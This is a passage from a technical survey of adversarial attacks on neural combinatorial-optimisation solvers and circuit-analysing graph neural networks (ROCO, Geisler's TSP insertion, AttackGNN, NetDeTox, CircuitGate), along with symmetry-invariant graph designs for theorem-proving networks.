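A detour through a city at (0.5, −0.05), just below the square, lengthens the bottom side by about 0.005 and the next-best links, the diagonals, by about 0.25. The condition holds, and the new best tour has length 4.005. At the centre the condition fails because all four sides tie and the detour adds no length to the diagonals. Inserting the city into any side would still give a best tour, of length 4.414, so the condition sometimes rejects positions for which the answer is easy to find.

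The position (0.5, 0.4) fails only because of the diagonals, which the best tour does not use. For distances in the plane, Geisler and colleagues exclude such pairs from the check using the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the cities. An optimal tour visits the corners of the hull in their order around it, so if $Z$ lies inside the hull, its two neighbours on the tour cannot be non-adjacent corners of the hull. On the square this excludes both diagonals, so (0.5, 0.4) now satisfies the condition for the bottom side. The centre still fails because the sides tie.

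A city outside the old hull needs more care because it becomes a corner and may leave a former corner in the interior. With the city at (0.5, −0.05), all five cities are corners, so the best tour visits them in order around the new hull.

The condition is strict on larger maps. A detour through $Z$ between two cities adds no length if $Z$ lies on the straight line between them, and 100 cities have thousands of such lines, so most positions in the middle of the map are close to several. For the most part, the attacker can add cities only near links of the optimal tour, where they barely change it. A solver that fails on such a map has therefore failed to handle a small change.

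### Attacks with five added cities

Geisler and colleagues added five cities to each map and used the solver's gradient to choose their positions. Positions vary continuously, so this search does not need the fractional edits and sampling of the attack on formulas. However, a gradient step can move a city to a place where the condition no longer holds. A repair step then moves the city until it holds again. If a city on the square drifts from (0.5, 0.4) to the centre, for example, moving it back towards the bottom side is enough. The amount by which the condition fails is

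$$\delta_Z(P,Q)-\min_{(A,B)\ne(P,Q)}\delta_Z(A,B)$$

which varies continuously with the position of $Z$, so its gradient can show which way to move.

The attack worked well against the solver by Prates and colleagues, which predicts whether a map has a tour within a target length. When such a tour existed, the attack usually made the network predict that it did not. The correct answer is certain because the attacker knows the exact length of the new best tour. On the square with a city at (0.5, −0.05), for example, the correct answer is yes for a target of 4.09 and no for a target of 3.92.

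NeuroSAT, which has a similar design and similar training pairs, also failed mainly on instances whose correct answer is yes. Even without an attack, the travelling salesperson network correctly classified just 80% of instances like those it was trained on, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

ConvTSP, which outputs a tour, was more robust. Under attack, its optimality gap rose above 2%, and its accuracy on the decision version fell by a relative 10%, equivalent to a drop from 80% to 72%. Its decoding step probably helps, because one poor link lengthens the tour only a little. The attack was also less direct, since it targeted the link probabilities.

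A gap of 2% is large compared with the 0.01% that Joshi and colleagues reported for ConvTSP on maps with 50 cities, but not with their 1.39% for 100 cities. Each map also has five extra cities, and the solver by Prates and colleagues loses accuracy on maps with more cities than it was trained on. Adding five cities at random positions that satisfy the condition would show how much of the damage comes from the extra cities alone.

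### Edits that cannot make the best solution worse

The insertion theorem applies to one problem and needs an optimal solution to start from. Lu and colleagues wanted to test solvers for many problems on instances too large to solve exactly. Their framework, ROCO (Robust Combinatorial Optimization), edits instances in ways that cannot make the optimum worse. An attack succeeds if the solver's answer gets worse anyway.

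Such edits either loosen a constraint or lower a cost. Loosening a constraint, for instance by dropping the requirement that one job must wait for another, keeps every old solution valid at the same cost and may allow new ones. Lowering a cost, for instance by halving the distance between two cities, makes every old solution cost the same or less. The old solutions include the one that the solver found before the edit, so when an attack succeeds, the solver has returned a worse solution than one it had already found for a harder version of the problem.

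The proof that the solver has moved further from the optimum takes one line. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the costs of the solver's answers before and after the edit, and let $o$ and $o'$ be the optimal costs. The change in the gap is

$$(s'-o')-(s-o)=(s'-s)+(o-o')$$

The guarantee makes the second bracket zero or positive. If the solver's cost rises, the first bracket is positive, so the gap grows by at least that rise. The gap as a share of the optimum also grows, since $s$ rises and $o$ does not, and neither result requires knowing $o$ or $o'$.

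In a small scheduling example of this test, two machines must run three jobs: $a$ and $b$, which take 2 hours each, and $x$, which takes 4. The solver is a simple rule, Shortest Job First, which starts the shortest available job whenever a machine is free. At first $b$ must wait for $a$, so the rule starts $a$ and $x$, runs $b$ after $a$, and finishes everything in 4 hours, which is optimal. The attacker then removes the requirement that $b$ wait. The rule now starts $a$ and $b$ together, leaves $x$ until hour 2, and finishes after 6 hours. The attack succeeds because the original 4-hour schedule is still valid and optimal, but the solver no longer finds a schedule that short.

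Suppose instead that $x$ had to wait for $a$ in the original problem. No schedule could then finish before hour 6, and the rule's schedule would finish at that hour. Removing the requirement produces the same final problem as before, and the rule gives the same poor schedule. But the solver's result is unchanged from the original problem, so the test records no failure.

| Requirement removed | Hours before (rule / best) | Hours after (rule / best) | Attack counted as successful |
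|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ waits for $a$ | 4 / 4 | 6 / 4 | Yes |
| $x$ waits for $a$ | 6 / 6 | 6 / 4 | No |

The test misses the failure in the bottom row because it uses only $s'-s$ and not $o-o'$. A solver that is equally poor on every instance also passes.

### Fourteen solver-problem pairs

Lu and colleagues tested solvers on four problems:

- **Scheduling.** Jobs from a benchmark of business database queries depend on one another and share limited computing resources. The goal is to finish all of them as early as possible, and the attacker removes dependencies.
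- **Asymmetric tours.** The distance from one city to another may differ from the distance back, and the attacker halves distances.
- **Maximum coverage.** The solver picks a limited number of sets so as to cover elements with the greatest total weight. The attacker adds elements to sets.
- **Coverage with a restriction.** Elements are black or white. The solver must cover as much black weight as possible without covering more than a fixed number of white elements, and the attacker adds black elements to sets.

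The attacker could make up to 20 edits in the first two problems and 10 in the others. Twenty edits affect about 5% of the 380 one-way distances on a map of 20 cities and 0.2% of those on a map of 100 cities.

The table shows how much worse the answers became at the smallest size of each problem. A negative number means they improved. The random column gives the average over 100 trials with randomly chosen edits, and the last column gives the results for the attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

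| Problem | Solver | Random edits | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 50 jobs | Shortest Job First | −0.5% | 1.4% |
| | Critical Path | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| | Tetris | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Asymmetric tours, 20 cities | Nearest Neighbour | −1.1% | 12.9% |
| | Furthest Insertion | −1.5% | 8.6% |
| | LKH3 | −2.7% | 0.1% |
| | MatNet | −2.6% | 0.6% |
| Maximum coverage, 100 sets | Greedy | −0.1% | 1.5% |
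| | CBC | 2.3% | 30.0% |
| | SCIP | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| | Gurobi | −0.1% | 1.1% |
| Restricted coverage, 30 sets | Local | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| | Greedy Average | −1.4% | 4.8% |
| | Gurobi | −1.8% | 24.4% |

MatNet is the only neural network among them. It was much harder to attack than Nearest Neighbour, which always travels to the closest unvisited city, but easier than LKH3, a leading hand-written local-search program. The ranking was the same on larger maps. With 100 cities, the trained attacker lengthened MatNet's tours by 2.0%, Nearest Neighbour's by 5.0% and LKH3's by 0.6%. A second copy of MatNet was trained on 10,000 fixed maps instead of a constant supply of new ones, and its tours lengthened slightly more than the first copy's at every size.

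Random edits usually improve a solver's answers. When they make the answers worse, as with Tetris, the solver is unstable even without an attacker. Halving randomly chosen distances shortened LKH3's tours by 2.7%, so the shortest possible tour probably also became shorter on many of the attacked maps. The attacks therefore probably did more damage than the last column shows.

Lu and colleagues rate Tetris as the most robust scheduler for 50 and 150 jobs because its schedules were still the shortest after the attack, but it also suffered the greatest relative loss at both sizes. Shortest Job First lost very little, but its schedules were poor from the start, so the attack had little room to make them worse. Schedule length after the attack is the more useful measure of robustness for choosing a scheduler, while the change in length is more useful for studying instability.

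### Gurobi under a time limit

The published version of the framework, *ROCO* (2023), highlights that Gurobi's solutions got worse by over 20%. Gurobi is a leading commercial solver with no trained network. It uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that can be proved to contain no better solution than the best found so far. Given enough time, this method finds an optimal solution and proves that it is optimal.

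Lu and colleagues gave the solver too little time, stopping it after one second on the smallest restricted coverage problems, where the black weight it covered fell from 18.89 to 14.27. The loss was smaller on larger problems with longer limits, at 12.5% for 60 sets and 2 seconds and 11.8% for 100 sets and 5 seconds. On ordinary maximum coverage, the loss never exceeded 1.5%. A busy server could slow the solver and make an attack look successful, so they adjusted each time limit to the machine's current speed, which they measured by repeatedly solving a small test problem.

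The time limits were tight even without an attack. On the unedited problems with 60 and 100 sets, Greedy Average, which repeatedly picks the set with the best ratio of new black weight to new white elements, covered more on average than Gurobi did, though each average comes from only ten test instances. When the researchers removed the time limit, Gurobi took much longer on attacked instances than on the originals. The edits had slowed its search, so it returned worse solutions when its time was limited.

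CBC, an open-source branch-and-bound solver, lost 27–30% on maximum coverage, and on some attacked instances it found no valid solution in time. SCIP, another open-source solver, lost at most 4.6% on the same problem. Solvers that don't use neural networks can therefore be fragile too, and the size of the loss varies widely even among those that use the same general method.

A slow exact solver is still better for the user than a network that answers wrongly. Branch and bound keeps a proven limit on how good the optimum could be, so when it stops early, the user can see how much its best solution might still be improved. Running it longer closes this gap. A network that has run its fixed number of rounds provides no such limit.

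ROCO differs from Geisler and colleagues' attack partly in what the attacker knows at the start. An attacker who knows an optimal tour and may change distances freely can easily track the optimum exactly, even without adding cities. Shortening one link of that tour shortens the whole tour by the same amount, and no other tour by more, so it stays optimal. ROCO does not track the optimum exactly, which lets it start from instances that nobody has solved.

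### Moving cities without a guarantee

Many natural edits fit neither scheme. Moving a city across a map shortens some distances and lengthens others, so the best tour may get longer or shorter. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (January 2026) makes such edits and judges the results by running a strong conventional solver on the same edited instance.

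The study attacks solvers for problems with several goals, such as tours that should be both fast and cheap. No single tour is best on both counts, so a solver returns a set of compromises. A common method is to give the goals weights, called a preference, and minimise the weighted sum:

$$g(\pi\mid\lambda)=\lambda_1 f_1(\pi)+\lambda_2 f_2(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a tour, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are its two costs, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ add up to 1. Solving the problem for many weights gives the set of compromises between the two costs. The three target networks, EMNH, PMOCO and CNH, each handle any choice of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with a single trained model or a quick adaptation of it.

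The attack assumes that a network which does badly for one preference will also produce a poor set overall. For each preference it starts from random instances like those in training and moves the input in the direction that increases

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(\pi\mid x)}{b(x)}\,\log p_\theta(\pi\mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(\pi\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to tour $\pi$ on instance $x$, $L$ is the tour's cost under the chosen preference, and $b$ is the average cost of several sampled tours. The more expensive a tour is relative to the average, the more weight it gets, so a step uphill shifts the network towards expensive tours. After each step the attack rescales the coordinates to fit the allowed range. It takes three steps and sets no explicit limit on how far a city may move. With 101 preferences and 100 starting instances for each, this produces 10,100 hard instances for a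 problem with two goals.

On two-goal tours with 20 cities, the attack lowered EMNH's hypervolume, the score for its set of compromises, by 8.9%, from 0.5042 to 0.4591. The score of the reference method, which runs the hand-written solver LKH on weighted sums of the two goals, also fell by 8.7%, so EMNH's gap to the reference rose only from 1.48% to 1.79%. Nearly all of EMNH's drop therefore occurred because the changed instances allow only worse compromises.

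The table shows this gap before and after the attack for problems with 50 cities, customers or items. In vehicle routing, trucks with limited capacity serve customers from a depot. In the knapsack problem, the solver chooses valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The knapsack reference is dynamic programming, which solves each weighted sum exactly.

| Problem | EMNH | PMOCO | CNH |
|---|---|---|---|
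| Tours, two goals | 1.49% → 1.89% | 1.85% → 1.96% | 1.53% → 1.80% |
| Tours, three goals | 3.90% → 4.39% | 3.72% → 4.13% | 3.48% → 3.76% |
| Vehicle routing, two goals | 2.93% → 4.73% | 1.88% → 3.41% | 1.59% → 3.15% |
| Knapsack, two goals | −2.07% → 4.73% | −1.81% → 5.00% | −2.68% → 4.10% |

The attack had little effect on tours and more on vehicle routing and knapsacks. In a few cases it failed to widen the gap at all. On two-goal tours with 100 cities, for example, PMOCO's gap fell from 3.34% to 3.23%. In a test on three-goal tours with up to ten gradient steps, the gap peaked at three steps and again at eight. A reliable search should not get weaker when it runs for longer, so a better one might find harder instances.

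Not every unusual instance is hard for these networks. When the researchers drew instances from three skewed distributions, the gaps on tours were mostly smaller than on ordinary instances. But when they placed cities in clusters and spread the clusters further apart, the gaps of PMOCO and CNH grew without any attack. A well-chosen random generator can therefore also reveal weaknesses in the networks.

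The study also ran ROCO's trained attacker on the same solvers. On two-goal tours with 20 cities, the reference score rose from 0.5118 to 0.5627 under ROCO's edits, as it should if they can only shorten distances, and fell to 0.4675 under the unrestricted attack. The unrestricted attack produced the larger gap in 22 of the 27 comparisons on tours and vehicle routing. However, ROCO searches for edits that raise the solver's own cost, so it does not optimise for this gap.

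All three networks have negative gaps on the unedited knapsack instances, which means they beat the dynamic programming reference. Even if a method solves every weighted sum exactly, it can miss compromises that no choice of weights would select. The reference is therefore not an upper limit on quality. EMNH's gap rose from −2.07% to 4.73%, which could mean that EMNH got worse, that the reference came closer to the optimum on the edited instances, or both.

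Routing heuristics have a similar problem. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) compared learned solvers with two leading hand-written ones on maps with different arrangements of cities. The arrangement affected both kinds of solver, though it affected the hand-written ones less. If an attack produces maps on which the reference solver also does badly, the gap between its solutions and the learned solver's will understate the damage.

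### What a worse answer proves

The methods differ in how much they assume at the start and in how much a failure proves.

| Method | What someone must compute | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Insert cities under the theorem's condition | The optimal tour of the original map, once | The exact optimality gap on the edited map |
| Loosen constraints or lower costs | No optimum | The gap has grown by at least the rise in the solver's cost |
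| Move cities freely | A strong conventional solution for each edited map | The edited map has a solution at least as good as the conventional one |

Suppose that lowering some distances on a map shortens the best tour from 100 to 96 and a learned solver's tour from 105 to 103. Anyone who tracks the optimum exactly will see that the learned solver's gap has grown from 5% to 7.3%. ROCO's test does not count this as a successful attack, because the learned solver's tour got shorter. If a conventional solver finds a tour of length 97 on the edited map, the gap must be at least 6.2%, but the attacker has to run that solver again for every map they want to judge.

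One can also combine the last two methods using less computation. If an edit only lowers distances, any tour of the original map is still valid and no longer than before. The tour of length 100 that a conventional solver found on the original map therefore has length at most 100 on the edited map, so the learned solver's tour of length 103 is at least 3% longer than the shortest one. This detects part of a failure that ROCO's own test misses, and it needs only one run of the conventional solver per original map, however many edited versions the attacker tries.

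## Rewriting a circuit that computes the same function

Chip designers use graph neural networks to label the parts of an unfamiliar circuit and to find copies of their own designs. A fair way to test such a network is to restructure a circuit while preserving its output for every combination of inputs, which is a stricter requirement than keeping a formula equisatisfiable.

### Gates and wires

A logic gate computes one bit from one or more input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate, or inverter, reverses its single input. A NAND gate outputs the opposite of an AND gate. A netlist records a circuit's gates and the wires between them, and becomes a graph with one node per gate and one edge per wire. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) describes a scheme in which each node's initial features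 are the gate's type, its neighbouring gates, its numbers of incoming and outgoing wires, and its connections to the circuit's inputs and outputs. Signals travel along a wire in only one direction, but Ni, Li and colleagues found in *Boolean-aware Boolean Circuit Classification* (2024) that a graph neural network classified circuits more accurately when messages could travel both ways.

Circuits for the same function can have very different graphs. Exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With AND, OR and NOT gates, one can build it as

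$$(a\land\neg b)\lor(\neg a\land b)$$

With NAND gates alone, one first computes $m = a \text{ NAND } b$ and then $(a \text{ NAND } m) \text{ NAND } (b \text{ NAND } m)$. A truth table confirms that the two circuits agree on all four input combinations:

| $a$ | $b$ | $a\land\neg b$ | $\neg a\land b$ | First output | $m$ | $a$ NAND $m$ | $b$ NAND $m$ | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
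| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Their graphs differ in size and share no gate type:

| | AND, OR and NOT | NAND only |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 5 | 4 |
| Nodes, including the two inputs | 7 | 6 |
| Edges | 8 | 8 |

Conversely, a tiny change to the graph can change the function. Moving one wire in the NAND circuit, so that the gate computing $b \text{ NAND } m$ receives $a$ instead of $b$, makes the circuit compute $a\land\neg b$, which is wrong for $a=0$, $b=1$. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackGNN* that an added edge can also connect two gate outputs to the same gate input, which violates the rules of circuit design. Attackers therefore cannot simply add and delete edges as they do in citation networks.

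### Checking equivalence with a solver

Truth tables quickly become too long to check. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs, so its table has about 18 quintillion rows. At a billion rows per second, checking them all would take more than 580 years. Engineers instead turn the question into a satisfiability problem:

1. Connect both circuits to the same inputs.
2. Feed each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if they differ.
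3. Combine the results with OR gates into a single output.
4. Translate the joined circuit into a formula and ask a SAT solver whether that output can be 1.

The translation gives every wire a variable and every gate a few clauses. For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$, the clauses are

$$(\neg c\lor a)\land(\neg c\lor b)\land(c\lor\neg a\lor\neg b)$$

These clauses are all true exactly when $c$ equals $a\land b$. The formula therefore grows only in proportion to the circuit's size. A satisfying assignment gives an input on which the circuits disagree, such as $a=0$, $b=1$ for the miswired XOR. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent.

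The solver may still need a very long time. *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting* (Zhao and Shamsi, 2022) notes that formal methods of this kind have to solve NP-hard problems, and that their running time grows faster than any polynomial. Practical tools are often much faster, because two versions of a circuit usually share many internal signals, which the tool can match one by one. Multipliers with different internal structures are still hard to compare.

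### Rules that make the check unnecessary

Attackers can avoid running a solver on every rewritten circuit by using only rewriting rules that are correct by construction. Such a rule replaces a small piece of a circuit with another that computes the same outputs from the same inputs. The rest of the circuit receives the same bits as before, so the whole circuit still computes the same function, even after many rules are applied in sequence. Attackers need to check each rule only once, on its own truth table. For a piece with four inputs, that table has 16 rows, even if the full circuit has thousands of inputs.

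These rules form a sound and efficient perturbation model for any question about the function. They are also standard in chip design. Zhao and Shamsi describe how ABC, a widely used open-source design program, replaces four-input pieces of a circuit with precomputed alternatives that save area or time.

A rule must cover a large enough piece of the circuit. Ni and colleagues give an example with the full adder, which adds three bits $A$, $B$ and $C$ and outputs a sum and a carry. Two ways to compute the carry are

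$$(A\land B)\lor(C\land(A\oplus B)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (A\land B)\lor(C\land(A\lor B))$$

The two carry formulas are equivalent, although replacing ⊕ with ∨ is not valid in general. The operators differ only when $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and in that case $A\land B$ already makes the carry 1. The first adder needs five gates because its sum and carry share $A\oplus B$, while the second needs six.

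### Ten designs, randomly restructured

Ni and colleagues tested whether a network can recognise a circuit after it has been rewritten. They took ten small designs of 158 to 351 nodes and applied random sequences of function-preserving optimisations to each. They then trained a two-layer graph convolutional network to identify which design each version came from.

The researchers used a looser definition of "the same circuit" than functional equivalence. They also put two circuits in the same class if reordering or negating inputs and outputs makes them equivalent. With $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, there are up to $2^n\,n!\,2^m\,m!$ ways to do this, or 384 for a full adder. They trained the network only on restructured circuits and tested it on all four types:

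| Test circuits | Accuracy | Accuracy with inverters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Restructured only | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Also with reordered inputs and outputs | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| Also with negated inputs and outputs | 80.6% | 98.8% |
| Also with both changes | 83.7% | 98.7% |

The drop to 80.6% does not show that the network fails on equivalent circuits, because negation changes the function. The 94.2% result does not show that the network recognises functions either, because a program that only counted inputs would identify every circuit correctly. Each of the ten designs has a different number of inputs, from 7 to 60, and restructuring does not change that number.

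Removing the inverters raises accuracy but discards information that determines the function. In a circuit with only AND gates and inverters, $a\lor b$ appears as $\neg(\neg a\land\neg b)$. Without inverters, $(a\lor b)\land c$ and $a\land b\land c$ have the same graph of two AND gates. The first is true for three of the eight input combinations and the second for one, and no reordering or negation of inputs and outputs makes them equivalent. Removing inverters works for ten dissimilar designs but could make it hard to distinguish designs that differ mainly in their inverters.

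### Modules and copies under attack

Zhao and Shamsi found that applying simple rewriting rules to randomly chosen gates was enough to drastically reduce a network's accuracy in identifying which operation each gate belongs to, such as addition or multiplication.

Gohil and colleagues developed a black-box attack that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most harmful sequence of function-preserving changes. One target, GNN-RE, assigns each gate to one of five module types, such as adders or multipliers, with a reported accuracy of 98.8%. The attack reduced this accuracy to 25% or less on all 24 test circuits, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among the five types.

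Another target, GNN4IP, compares two circuits and gives them a similarity score between −1 and 1. It treats a score above 0 as a sign of copying and has a reported accuracy of 94.6%. For each of 31 circuits, the attack found rewritten versions that scored below 0, even though the originals were in GNN4IP's training data. An early version of the attack that restructured the circuits less failed on most of them, so GNN4IP can still detect copying after some rewriting.

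Gohil and colleagues also rewrote two unrelated processor designs and found more than 100 versions of each that GNN4IP wrongly classified as copies of the other. A company that relied on its scores could therefore accuse an innocent competitor as well as miss a real copy.

They excluded one network, a detector of malicious logic, from the attack because it already labelled all 34 test circuits as infected, although 15 were clean. If one only counted changed predictions, it would look perfectly robust, like the network described earlier that puts every node in the same class.

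In *NetDeTox*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) attacked the same two networks, also using a language model. They tried six language models on each circuit. GNN-RE's accuracy fell to 25% or less in 141 of 144 cases, and GNN4IP missed the copy in 168 of 186. The 31 circuits in the copy test are variants of only three small benchmark designs, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed on other types of circuit.

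A copied design remains a copy however someone restructures it, so errors on copies are clear. Module labels are less certain because they record where a gate came from, and restructuring can merge the logic of neighbouring modules. A gate's correct label can therefore be unclear even when the circuit computes the same function. Gohil and colleagues used a commercial design program that keeps the gates' names, so they could trace the labels through the rewrite.

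In *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*, Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026) altered the numbers that describe the gates, such as the number of incoming wires, instead of rewriting the circuit. The table shows how this affected four tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a gate's type | 92.3% | 69.3% |
| Finding individual malicious gates | 100% | 16.0% |
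| Finding malicious regions | 99.0% | 90.3% |
| Finding malicious circuits | 92.9% | 64.3% |

These figures measure how sensitive the networks are to changes in their input, but they don't show how the networks handle equivalent circuits. An altered feature can have a value that is impossible in a real circuit, such as 2.3 incoming wires for a gate, and *R-HTDetector* (2022) notes that reconstructing a circuit from altered feature values is extremely difficult. Some changes may also have been large enough to describe a different gate, so the original label might no longer be correct. The last row is based on only 14 circuits.

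All these attacks change the circuit after the network has been trained, but *PoisonedGNN* (2023) shows that an attacker who can tamper with training can plant a backdoor in a network that classifies circuits.

### Area as a budget

An edge budget is a poor measure of how much a rewrite changes a circuit. The two XOR circuits, for example, have the same number of edges but no gate type in common.

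Added chip area is a more natural budget because it measures what the rewrite costs the attacker. Larger circuits use more silicon, so fewer chips fit on a wafer and each costs more to make. Area also accounts for differences in gate size. In the usual transistor designs, an inverter needs two transistors, a two-input NAND gate four, and a two-input AND or OR gate six, so the XOR circuit with AND, OR and NOT gates needs 22 transistors, while the NAND version needs 16.

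Wang and colleagues compared how much area their attack and the earlier one added. The table shows averages over all test circuits, with the range across the six language models.

| Task attacked | Gohil and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling modules | 71% | 14–33% |
| Recognising copies | 62% | 37–75% |

The newer attack added much less area to modules. For copies, the added area depended on the language model, and two of the six models added more than the earlier attack. A strict limit on area would therefore exclude many of the successful rewrites. For example, if a copied chip could be at most 20% larger, the average rewrite in the copy test would be too large under either attack.

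Individual circuits differed widely from the average. The earlier attack increased the area by 49–128% for variants of the two smaller designs in the copy test, but by only 9–14% for variants of the largest. On the largest design, the newer attack usually added almost nothing and sometimes reduced the area, by up to 27%. A reduction means that the original contained avoidable logic, so the measured increase depends partly on how well someone had optimised the circuit before the attack. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the rewritten circuits were slower or used more power, which would also matter to a manufacturer.

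### Comparing functions instead of gate patterns

The attacks succeed because the networks rely on patterns of gates that rewriting can change. If a company instead uses an exact equivalence check to compare its design with a suspected copy, no function-preserving rewrite can make the two appear different. Checking a circuit against a trusted version also reveals any added logic that changes an output, even for only one input.

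Comparing two circuits takes solver time, and someone must also determine which of their inputs and outputs correspond. If their names and order are unknown, 64 inputs alone can be matched in about $10^{89}$ ways, although practical methods rule out most of these. Finding a copied module inside a larger chip also requires locating its boundaries.

Equivalence can also be the wrong criterion. *AppGNN* (2022) notes that formal matching against a library of reference circuits may miss modules with non-standard implementations. For example, an approximate adder saves resources by allowing small errors in the sum, so it is not equivalent to an exact adder, but an engineer would still label it an adder. Conversely, two companies can independently design equivalent adders, so a match does not prove copying.

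An option that takes less computation is to normalise two circuits before comparing them, by converting both to the same gate types and running the same optimisation program on each. This removes some differences in structure, but equivalent circuits can still end up with different graphs. A reduced ordered binary decision diagram, which represents a function as a graph of successive decisions about its inputs, is unique for each function once the order of the inputs is fixed. For multiplication, however, its size grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order.

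Another option is to give the network information about functions. Zhao and Shamsi found that accuracy on rewritten circuits improved when they added such features. *Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists the features as truth-table information, signal probability and NPN class. An NPN class groups functions that become equal after reordering or negating their inputs or negating their output. The 65,536 functions of four inputs fall into only 222 NPN classes, so this feature is practical for small pieces of a circuit.

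Signal probability is the share of input combinations for which a gate outputs 1. It is 1/4 for an AND of two inputs and 1/2 for an XOR. Equivalent circuits have the same signal probability at their outputs, but circuits that compute different functions can also have the same one. For example, the function that returns $a$ has probability 1/2, as XOR does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitGate*, use a similar idea to train a network. If the inputs of an AND gate are 1 with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, its output probability $p$ must satisfy

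$$\max(0,\;p_a+p_b-1)\;\le\;p\;\le\;\min(p_a,p_b)$$

With input probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the output probability must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Training penalises predictions outside these limits, which hold even when the inputs depend on one another. CircuitGate also gives each gate features that record which of the circuit's inputs can reach it, and whether through an odd or even number of inversions. Computing these features took 14 seconds for a circuit of 525,762 nodes.

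Zhang and colleagues applied four function-preserving transformations to 20 circuits and compared each network's internal representations before and after. CircuitGate's similarity averaged 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, while 12 other networks averaged between 0.47 and 0.74. The transformations were fixed in advance, so the test does not measure how a network would respond to rewrites chosen to fool it. Similar representations also do not guarantee correct answers.

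CircuitGate was much less reliable at identifying exactly equivalent gates. Its F1 score, which combines the share of equivalent pairs found with the share of reported pairs that are correct, was 0.95 on one benchmark but only 0.11 on another. A score that low means the network missed most of the equivalent pairs, was wrong about most of the pairs it reported, or both. A solver can check each reported pair and remove the false matches, but it cannot recover equivalent pairs the network missed.

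## Symmetries built into the network and differences it cannot see

The circuit rewrites fooled networks because they changed the graph without changing the function. A designer can rule out some attacks of this kind by choosing a representation in which the edit leaves the graph identical. The network then receives the same input before and after the edit, so its output cannot change, whatever its weights are.

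The literal-clause graph with negation edges gives this protection whenever two formulas are equal up to renaming, but some other graphs do not. A variable-clause graph has one node per variable and marks each edge as positive or negative. Swapping $x$ with its negation turns $(x\lor y)\land(\neg x)$ into $(\neg x\lor y)\land(x)$, which changes the edge of the one-literal clause from negative to positive. Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that a formula with $n$ variables can therefore have up to $2^n$ different variable-clause graphs.

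### Dropping the names of variables

Theorem provers work with richer formulas, which contain quantifiers ("for all", written ∀, and "there is", written ∃), functions, and predicates such as $P(x)$, which states a property of $x$. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, introduced a network for such formulas called FormulaNet. Its task is to predict whether a known statement will be useful in proving a given conjecture. It converts $\forall x\,\exists y\,(P(x)\land Q(x,y))$ into a graph in four steps:

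1. Parse the formula into a tree. The root is ∀, followed by ∃ and then ∧, which has $P$ and $Q$ below it. $P$ has one leaf, $x$, and $Q$ has two, $x$ and $y$.
2. Link each quantifier to its variables. This adds edges from ∀ to both leaves named $x$ and from ∃ to $y$.
3. Merge the leaves that stand for the same variable. The two leaves named $x$ become one node, which leaves seven nodes.
4. Replace the names $x$ and $y$ with the common label VAR.

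The formula $\forall u\,\exists w\,(P(u)\land Q(u,w))$ produces the same graph. The edges still distinguish the two variables, since only one VAR node has an edge from ∀.

Wang and colleagues measured how much variable names matter by training four versions of the network and testing them on the same formulas before and after randomly permuting the names. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

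| Input to the network | Original names | Permuted names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with names | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Graph with names | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Tree without names | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Graph without names | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Both versions that received names lost more than six percentage points on the permuted formulas, although these mean the same as the originals. Removing the names from the tree prevents this loss, but the tree then no longer shows that the variable in $P(x)$ also occurs in $Q(x,y)$. The merged nodes and quantifier edges restore that information. The permutations were random, so an attacker who searched for the worst renaming might have done more damage to the versions with names, but no renaming can affect the other two.

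This experiment used a basic version of FormulaNet that ignores the order of arguments, so the network receives the same graph for $Q(x,y)$ and $Q(y,x)$. Suppose the formula is about the natural numbers, $P$ is true of all of them, and $Q(x,y)$ stands for "$x$ is less than $y$". The original formula then means that every number has a larger one, which is true. With the arguments swapped, it means that every number has a smaller one, which is false for 0. The full version of FormulaNet adds messages that depend on the order of a node's arguments, which raised test accuracy from 89.1% to 90.3%. The best earlier result was 83%.

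FormulaNet still relies on the names of constants, functions and predicates. Its vocabulary contains 1,906 names from training, and it labels all others UNKNOWN. It was 81.5% accurate even without message passing, when its only information was which symbols a formula contained. Consistently renaming functions would therefore remove much of the information it uses.

### Dropping the names of functions and predicates

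Automated provers usually convert a problem into clauses, which introduces new function and predicate names. In DeepMath, a collection of mathematical theorems, such names make up almost 40% of all symbols. A network cannot learn their meaning in training because they differ from problem to problem. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) therefore removes all names. In its graph, each function or predicate is an unlabelled node linked to the places where it occurs, and the network has to infer its role from those links.

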